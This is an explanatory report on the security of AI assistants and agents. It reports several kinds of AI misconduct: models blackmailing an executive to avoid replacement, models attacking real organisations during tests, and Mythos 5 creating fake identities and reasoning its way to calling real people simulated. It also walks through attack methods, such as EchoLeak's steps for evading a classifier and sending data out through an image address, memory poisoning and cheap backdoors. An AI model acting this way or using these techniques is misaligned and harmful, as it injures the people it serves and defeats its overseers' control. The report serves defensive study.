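Fine-tuning produced high separation largely by sacrificing usefulness. The fine-tuned Llama-2 followed only about one in six probes that were genuine instructions. The chosen prompt raised both separation and usefulness for five of the nine models, but only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored high on both. However, GPT-4 had helped write the tests, and it still obeyed hundreds of probes it had been told to treat as data.

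These models are now far out of date, and the plain test was somewhat unfair to them because it put the data in the user's message, which developers train models to obey. The test was also too easy in one respect, because the researchers used harmless questions they had written in advance as probes, whereas an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it works. A separation score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of attacks would fail.

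### Marking data and ranking instructions

The simplest way to separate instructions from data is to put outside text between tags and tell the model that the tagged text is data. David C accepts that this makes injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. One reason is that an attacker can include a closing tag in the outside text. An application can strip forged tags from incoming text, but genuine tags are also weak.

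Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what role tags do inside a model. These markers show whether text comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a classifier to recognise each tag's effect on the model's internal activity. They then put real user messages inside tool tags. In four open models, the classifier still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being the user's, on average, because the models relied more on the text's style than on its tag.

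This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarised a web page. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, sometimes adding a statement that what followed came from the user. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most. The four models tested had at most 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the largest commercial models may keep roles apart better.

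Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy puts the system message first, followed by the application developer, the user and the output of tools. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this hierarchy while another model attacked it. The attacking model repeatedly rewrote a low-ranking message to try to make GPT-5-Mini break a high-ranking rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program checked whether the rule had been broken.

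The training raised average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. On OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, the score rose from 44% to 100%. Human testers who could adapt their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. As a modest side effect, the share of chat responses that beat an older model's fell from 71% to 66%. This trade-off is much better than the one Zverev and colleagues found, which shows that their fine-tuning results do not always hold.

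Ranking instructions still doesn't separate them from data. Under Guo and colleagues' definition of the hierarchy, a model follows a lower-ranking instruction whenever it is compatible with every higher-ranking one. If the user asks the office assistant for a summary and an email asks it to forward a contract, the assistant can do both. The hierarchy blocks the theft only if a higher-ranking instruction forbids forwarding the contract or the model has learned to ignore commands in tool output. Models also don't treat rank as a strict rule. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers labelled instructions with privilege numbers, changing the numbers affected the models' behaviour even when the order stayed the same.

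### Separate embeddings

A more direct approach changes the model's architecture. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its later layers process. Normally the word "delete" has the same embedding in a developer's prompt as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the word's role from the surrounding text.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens. Their method splits each data token's embedding, which is a list of numbers, into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The application selects which tokens to rotate based on their source, and nothing an attacker writes can undo the rotation.

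The team applied the method to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary tasks that included no attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for versions that used tags and an explanatory prompt, with little loss of usefulness in most cases. On four tests of indirect prompt injection, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data, was barely better than tags on average. When the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions instead, one of their models followed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself made the difference.

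Many attacks still worked. A simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the first layers onward, so the models had the information about where the text came from. The rotation labels a token as data, but nothing forces the later layers to use the label. The experiments also covered only single exchanges in which the application knew each token's role in advance. An agent that repeatedly reads and acts would be a harder test.

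### Could any model separate them?

All of this supports the claim that present models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), no widely adopted solution exists yet. Showing that no model could ever separate them would take a different kind of argument, and the fact that models only predict the next token isn't enough. Computer memory also stores programs and data in the same form, and attackers exploited this by getting computers to run data as code. Processor makers responded by adding a way to mark areas of memory as not executable.

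Researchers have proposed similar marks for language models, including blocks of data that a model could read but not obey. These marks are hard to enforce because a model has no separate step for obeying text, whereas a processor executes an instruction in a distinct step that the hardware can block. Text affects a model's output through the same calculations whether the model summarises the text or follows it.

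Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text together. They look at control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool. These decisions may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how someone has worded or encoded it. The proof has three steps:

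1. The model cannot always tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible method makes errors at a rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text look identical inside the model to 1 when they never overlap.
2. Untrusted text takes part in the calculations behind control decisions. A model that shut it out completely could not summarise it.
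3. Training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can choose from an unlimited number. Correct behaviour on the first group does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

This proves less than the word "impossible" suggests, because the third step shows only that training examples alone cannot guarantee the property. A model could still have it. A model that refused every request and never called a tool would have the property, and so would one that obeyed every injected command however the attacker phrased it, because neither model's decisions would depend on the wording. Having the property therefore does not mean that a model separates instructions from data.

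Pant and colleagues also exempt designs that enforce a separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text or an outside program that authorises each tool call. They cite ASIDE as an early example of this kind of architecture, although its remaining failures suggest an unforgeable label is not enough.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors include researchers from Google and Nvidia, conjectures, but does not prove, that persistent attackers will always evade separation that depends on the model. This fits the record so far and is a sensible assumption for anyone designing a system today. But it is also a prediction about future architectures, and the evidence supports little more than David C's "may never".

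### Instructions an assistant should follow

Strict separation would suit the CV scorer, which never needs to follow instructions in a CV, but would work less well for a general assistant. An agent may have to learn how to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation, or follow a link that a web page gives for more details. A user might tell the office assistant to do whatever a colleague asks in an email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this kind of delegation as a separate case, in which the attacker hides a command in a document the user has told the agent to follow.

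The same survey found that most tests of prompt injection leave such cases out. In those tests, the user's request alone usually determines what the agent should do, so a model could score well by ignoring everything in the data that looks like an instruction. Newer tests are more demanding. *RAISED* (2026) describes a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks in which some third-party instructions are legitimate and others are attacks. *No More, No Less* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that work in a computer terminal, where helpful cues and distractions appear in the same places.

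These tasks require recognising an instruction and also deciding whether it has any authority. Web browsers deal with a similar problem when a page loads a script from another site. The browser knows the script's address, so it can check it against the page's rules, and it can restrict what the script does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents lack reliable versions of both safeguards. The source of an instruction is hard to establish, and the limits on what it can do often depend on trained behaviour such as the instruction hierarchy.

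Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack that arrives as text. A CV can falsely state that the candidate has the required qualification, and an invoice can contain a criminal's account number. An assistant that pays the invoice has followed only its user's instructions, but the money still goes to the criminal.

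## Threats that start inside the organisation or the model

Perimeter security is at least designed for attacks by outsiders, such as the competitor who emails the office assistant or the applicant who hides a sentence in a CV. It is less suited to dealing with an employee who misuses a model through a valid login, and even less to a model that harms someone while carrying out its assigned task, with no attacker involved.

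### Employees with valid logins

An employee might sign in to the company's assistant and use a jailbreak to make it write malware. A zero-trust checkpoint would correctly confirm the employee's identity, working group and laptop, but none of those checks reveals what the employee wants to do. Authorisation helps more in ordinary software, where an administrator can let someone view invoices but not approve them. A chat window's only function is sending text, and anyone allowed to use it can send any text.

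People who look for jailbreaks can still find them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes the model, like many of its peers, as susceptible to jailbreaks that attackers adapt as they go. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These results show that a determined user can succeed, but they don't measure how many users try.

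The damage a jailbreak can do to an employer depends on the assistant's permissions. If the assistant can open only the files its user can open, a jailbreak gives that employee no new files. But if it runs under a shared account that can read the whole file store, its refusals may be all that stops a junior clerk from reading the payroll files, and a jailbreak can get past them.

Employees who paste confidential data into outside services usually mean no harm. Someone who wants a quick summary might copy a draft contract into a personal chatbot account. This sends the contract outside the company, even though the employee was allowed to read it. The company's login system isn't involved because the account belongs to another service.

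Netskope, which sells software for monitoring cloud services, uses anonymised customer traffic to count violations of organisations' rules on sending data to generative AI. In its Cloud and Threat Report for 2026, the average organisation had 223 violations a month, about twice as many as a year earlier. The count includes only what those rules detect, so it misses an employee who retypes a paragraph on a home computer. A violation is also not always a leak, because the software can block the attempt.

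Companies already use tools that scan outgoing data for confidential material. Those tools can cover chatbots too, and providing an approved chatbot gives staff less reason to use their own accounts. Chatbots differ mainly in that people have to give them their text to get anything useful back, so a ban on pasting also blocks much of the legitimate use.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on "agentic misalignment", its term for a model deliberately harming the organisation it works for, as a disloyal employee might. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to email at fictional companies, and let them send messages without approval. The researchers then introduced a plan to replace the model, a change of company strategy that conflicted with its goal, or both.

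In the best-known scenario, the model read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential designs to a competitor. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

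The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options and put the compromising information where the models would find it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The experiments therefore showed a possible kind of insider threat but not how likely it was. These models are now obsolete, and the incidents of the following year happened for different reasons.

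### Models that attacked real targets during tests

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. These tests typically ask a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The testers wanted the models to carry out attacks, but not on these targets. They had also switched off some of the safeguards that public products have, to measure the models' full abilities.

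OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. During testing, models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet and to keep them separate from one another in these tests, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work.

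The agents were trying to pass their test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Most agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but many carried on for days because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and left without joining in. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a different agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO".

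After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
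- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It had relied on the models' own statements that their targets were simulated. By September, after a fuller investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, it had revised that view (Anthropic, 2026). It now saw biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

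The researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and it continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, an important difference from the blackmail experiments.

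Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company after Irregular, an outside testing firm, accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular had also provided the environments for Anthropic's tests. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta that the incident raised fundamental questions about the company's containment and its ability to detect unusual behaviour in real time.

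### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such behaviour in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

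In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

AISI accepts some responsibility. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended.

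Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. In a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. Starting from the point just before the model submitted its malicious code, they added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The researchers then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

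After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. With a further section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A company therefore can't learn how an agent will behave just by asking it whether an action would be acceptable.

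Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated also fit badly with an honest mistake. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have justified continuing. They describe this as "motivated reasoning", probably directed at finishing the task, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to establish the cause.

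To see whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, repeating each challenge several times for most models. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave for not doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
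|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero but mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where the attack is easier. GPT-6 Astra's zero is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

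The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Anthropic has some evidence that the models did improve, since additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

Other tests do not show a simple rise in misbehaviour as models become more capable. In one analysis, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, with no clear relationship to capability. In another, it found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, although the models may have noticed they were being tested.

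### Adding the model to a threat model

The 60% figure does not apply to an office assistant, because these models had instructions to hack something, often faced very hard tasks and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

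The incidents still justify adding the model to the list of possible sources of harm. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to get a contract approved by Friday, and the manager who must approve it is away. An assistant that can send messages from the manager's account could write the approval itself, even though nobody has sent it a malicious email or poisoned its training data. This hypothetical case shares some features with the incidents, namely a task with no permitted solution and access that makes a forbidden one possible.

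A designer can look for such cases without deciding whether a model has intentions, by asking what the assistant could do with its permissions if it pursued the task and ignored everyone else's interests. The answer should not depend on the model's own account of whether an action is safe, because Mythos 5 often wrongly described its actions as safe, which let it continue.

### What carries over from human insiders

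Organisations usually guard against dishonest or careless employees with least privilege, separation of duties (requiring a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as a large payment) and monitoring. The incidents provide a good deal of support for the view that these measures will also work on models, but a model differs from an employee in ways that affect how well each measure works.

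| | Human insider | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Often money, a grievance or a wish to save time | Completing the assigned task, in the 2026 incidents |
| Deterrence | Can lose a job or go to prison | Has no comparable penalty to fear |
| Speed | Works at human speed and needs rest | Can work continuously; Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work |
| Copies | One person | Many at once, with the same trained tendencies |

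Least privilege carries over best because it limits access whatever the motive. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Employers often give trusted employees more access than any one job requires and rely on their judgement. Doing the same with an AI agent is riskier because it may try every route open to it. Kok Tin Gan of the security company NyxLab, quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, stresses what authority an AI has and which of its actions require approval.

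Separation of duties worked in the AISI test, where the maintainer refused the malicious code, but AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. A second copy of the model would be a poor substitute as approver, since both copies may make the same mistake. In Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, for example, all four runs attacked the same real company. Even a separate monitor can be misled. A new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning and wrongly classified the targets as simulated.

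Copies of a model can also help one another. One agent in AISI's test left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Limiting each agent separately is therefore not enough if several agents can write to the same place.

Monitoring was the most obvious gap. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents involved different failures but shared one failure, that "they weren't being monitored". Through general security monitoring, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier.

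OpenAI's agents found exposed credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July, and two days later they had administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters. A monthly review of logs might catch an employee who steals slowly, but it would have come far too late here. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

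Vetting and deterrence carry over less well to models. An employer can check a candidate's history or notice a grievance. The nearest equivalent for a model is testing before release, and Anthropic's testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Punishment has no clear equivalent. The threat of replacement might keep an employee honest, but in the 2025 experiments it helped provoke the blackmail.

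Developers can instead change the conditions that lead to trouble. OpenAI is training its models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely when they cannot finish. Developers can also investigate a model in ways an employer could not investigate a person. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues reran the same decision 225 times for each model, varying how much the model knew about the maintainer.

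## Attacks that use only permitted access

The example of a competitor emailing instructions to an office assistant was invented, but Microsoft 365 Copilot was open to a similar attack. Copilot answers employees' questions from their own email, files and chats. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it had fixed the flaw, which its discoverers called EchoLeak.

Ravia (2025) describes the attack for Aim Labs, the research team that reported it, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Microsoft calls the flaw "AI command injection" that could help an "unauthorized attacker" in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft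 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

### How EchoLeak worked

The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attacker who had no account at the company and could not type anything into Copilot. The attacker could only send an email. The attack worked without the victim clicking on anything, as long as the victim kept using Copilot.

1. The email arrives. Copilot had a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming content. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, with no mention of AI.
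2. Copilot retrieves the email. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office subjects, such as leave and staff onboarding, so that it would match many different questions.
3. Internal data enters the answer. The email told Copilot to choose the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address. The context could include the user's earlier messages and any document Copilot had fetched.
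4. The data leaves. Copilot's answer included an image with that address. Browsers load images automatically, so the request for the image carried the secret with it.

Two more safeguards should have stopped the last step. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request. The service passed the secret to the attacker's server. The email had also told its "recipient" never to mention the email, which kept Copilot from listing it as a source.

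A company's ordinary defences would have had little to work with:

| Step | Permitted access | Firewall | Login check | Malware scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Anyone may email an employee | Normal mail traffic | No login to check | Text with no malicious code |
| Copilot retrieves it | Copilot may search the user's mailbox | A normal connection to Microsoft | A valid user | No new file |
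| Internal data enters the answer | Copilot may read what the user may read | The same connection | The same valid user | Ordinary text |
| The browser loads the image | The browser may contact approved Microsoft services | An encrypted connection to Microsoft Teams | No new login | A request for an image |

In the last step, the connection to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's computers, so a firewall that blocked the attacker's address would not have helped. A company that decrypts and inspects its outgoing traffic might have spotted the secret in the image address, but only if it had a reason to distrust requests to Microsoft.

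As Microsoft said, the attacker was unauthorised, but the request for the data came from Copilot, which was authorised. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no setting available to a customer's administrator could have prevented the attack.

Ravia, whose company sold protection against such attacks, made the debatable claim that EchoLeak was the first practical attack on an LLM application. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia said that earlier attacks either needed the user to point a chatbot at a malicious page or could leak only tightly limited information, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

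### Ambient authority

Copilot could read the secret because it ran with the permissions of a user who could. Security engineers call this ambient authority. A program with ambient authority can use every permission of the account it runs under, whatever task it is doing. On most office computers, even a calculator could open the user's documents, but this rarely matters because its code contains no instruction to do so. An agent, however, chooses its actions based on text, so anyone who can influence that text may be able to use the agent as a confused deputy, with access to all of its permissions.

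Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix "suid" program, which runs with its owner's permissions instead of those of the person who starts it. Programmers try to keep suid programs small and strict because untrusted people will run them, but Copilot accepts almost any request in ordinary language.

Ravia calls the central problem "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. An email from outside the company should not influence what happens to internal documents. Ordinary access control can't express this rule because it checks whether the user may read a document, and in EchoLeak the user had permission.

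A malicious program can use an agent's authority, just as a malicious email can. The security company LayerX found that Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that acts on web pages for its user, accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website without checking which program had put the script there. Another extension could therefore make Claude act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub accounts, even though Chrome had correctly given that extension no permissions of its own.

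The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (September 2026) reported a demonstration in which a single extension hijacked AI features in five products and, in some cases, gained access to files, sensors and browser data.

### Model output as an attack path

Copilot's answer in EchoLeak was only text, and it did no harm until the browser treated part of it as an image to load. Once untrusted text has entered a model's context, an attacker may have determined any part of the answer, so the component that receives the answer needs to treat it as untrusted input. Developers can easily omit the checks they would apply to a stranger's message, because they think of the answer as their own application's output.

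The risk is greater with coding agents, because another program may run what they write. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's digest, describes seven sandbox escapes in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agents usually wrote files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran, rather than breaking through the sandbox directly.

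In another case in the digest, researchers at Intezer hid tiny text on a web page that got Kiro, an AWS coding tool, to rewrite its own configuration file, in effect editing the rules about what it should trust. Kiro then launched a server under the attacker's control, with the developer's privileges. AWS has fixed the flaw.

The software that developers use to build agents can have the same weakness. In "When prompts become shells" (May 2026), Microsoft disclosed two flaws in its Semantic Kernel toolkit that let attackers run their own code. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* rates their severity 9.9 out of 10.

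Sometimes the harm happens in a program that the agent's designers did not think to check. Adversa AI also summarises an attack by Johann Rehberger in which an agent's output contained control codes for the macOS Terminal, which displayed it. The codes caused the Terminal to leak data through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Controls on the agent's own connections did not help because the Terminal made the connection.

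Even a strict rule about output can leave a gap. An attacker might tell Claude to add a user's secrets to the address of a web page it fetches. Willison (2026) explains that Anthropic tried to prevent this by letting Claude fetch only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. Ayush Paul found a way round the rule. According to Adversa AI, Paul had Claude follow links arranged alphabetically, so its choice of links revealed stored personal details one letter at a time without Claude having to write them into an address.

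### Four findings from July 2026

In July 2026, several research teams published work on agents within a few days of one another. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups four of these findings and argues that they all show how a model's mistakes become exploitable once it has access to someone's email and the power to act. Research from that month covers a forged click, a false memory, tools that change after approval and a cheap backdoor.

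The Hacker News (2026) reported that, after the earlier problem with Claude for Chrome, Anthropic had limited outside callers to a fixed set of nine tasks. These included reading Gmail, opening Google Docs and changing sales records in Salesforce. The extension started a task when the user clicked, but it never checked that a person had made the click, so another extension could forge one, as Manifold Security did. TechRadar reported that the attack still worked on 7 July.

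This attack works only if the victim has already installed a rogue extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, which many security teams would call a breach in itself. By default, Claude also asks for approval before it acts. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with that setting and 9.6 when the user had let Claude act without asking.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses no rogue software to plant false memories in personal agents that keep notes about their users between sessions. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack counted as a success only if the agent saved a false fact or preference, gave the user no sign of this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it. A criminal might use such an email to plant false bank details for a supplier, then wait for the user to ask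 the agent to pay a bill.

Zhang and colleagues built their own agent and trained another model to write emails that this agent would save to its notes without telling the user. They then sent the emails through a working email system to agents they had not used in training. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases against the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and running Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may resist better. The team also assumed that users do not routinely read their agent's saved notes, which seems realistic. The agents took only actions they were permitted to take, since a personal assistant has to read email and remember things.

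*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* is a six-week study by PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI tools. PromptArmor tracked changes to connectors, which let Claude or ChatGPT act in other companies' applications, but did not attack anything. Of 2,517 connectors already live, 931 changed during that time, and 21 that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could change data rose from 3 to 10.

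PromptArmor found that users rarely received a notice or a new request for consent. The figures are evidence that permitted access can grow to cover much more than the user intended, though many of the changes were probably just new features and may not have harmed anyone.

Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* reports that this took ten training examples and less than $100. The backdoor could let an attacker run code on the victim's computer. This attack fits less clearly with the other three, because the attacker tampers with the model before the victim gives it any access.

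Constantin's explanation therefore fits the forged click and the false memory best. More broadly, in all four cases someone decides to trust one thing and the system extends that trust to another. Claude for Chrome was meant to accept its user's clicks but also accepted clicks generated by a program. The personal agents were meant to rely on their own notes, but a stranger had helped write those notes. Approval of a connector with 8 tools came to cover 24 tools, and someone who trusts a well-known open model may download an altered copy of it.

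### Criminal use in 2026

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. The research group Zenity Labs gave another at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, taking over the assistants in five AI browsers with ordinary content. Notebookcheck reported that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and that the victim did not have to click on anything. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has lost data to it.

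In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that cybercriminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to use against AI agents. This does not show that they have used the tools successfully.

SecureW2 says that attackers also exploited a flaw in Microsoft's agent platform, Azure AI Foundry, before Microsoft could fix it. The flaw let them gain extra privileges. This is weak evidence about prompt injection, because a privilege flaw does not have to involve a model following a stranger's instructions.

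The evidence that these attacks work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that criminals profit from them. Criminals may have little need for them while stolen passwords still work, or some victims may not have noticed the attacks. A company deciding how much to spend on protection should not treat the success rates in Zhang and colleagues' tests as its chance of being attacked.

### Two replies from conventional security

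Web developers faced attacks that used only permitted access long before language models existed. In cross-site request forgery, a user who is logged in to a bank visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send the bank a payment request. The browser may attach the user's login cookie automatically, so the request looks genuine. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into the bank. Ambient authority is the cause here too, because the browser adds the user's authority to a request the user never made.

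Developers responded by having websites put a secret value in their own forms and reject any request that lacked it. Browsers also began to restrict when they send cookies with requests from other sites, and neither measure required a new theory of security.

Some attacks on agents closely resemble this one. Zenity Labs found a flaw it called AgentForger in ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents. It reported that when a logged-in victim clicked a prepared link, the builder opened and automatically submitted a prompt contained in the link. The resulting agent could use any service the victim had already connected, such as Outlook or Google Drive, so no new consent screen appeared. The Decoder reported that the prompt could also turn off the requirement for human approval. The agent then checked for new instructions every five minutes.

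An ordinary cross-site forgery usually produces a single request, whereas this one left behind an agent that kept working. The repair was still conventional. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* says that within four days of the report, OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the prompt. The forged click in Claude for Chrome is similarly simple to fix, since browsers already label clicks generated by a program.

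This reply works less well for EchoLeak. A website can reject a forged request because the request has a single source, and the site can check whether that source was its own form. Copilot's answer drew on the employee's question, the attacker's email and the company's documents, so there was no single source to check.

The second reply is that EchoLeak did breach a boundary when it sent data out. It had to get past the link filter and the list of approved image addresses, and Ravia counts the bypass of that list as a traditional vulnerability. If either safeguard had held, the secret would have stayed in the employee's own chat window, where the employee was allowed to see it. Blocking outbound data also works whether or not the model follows the email's instructions, so it is a more dependable defence than trying to recognise every malicious message.

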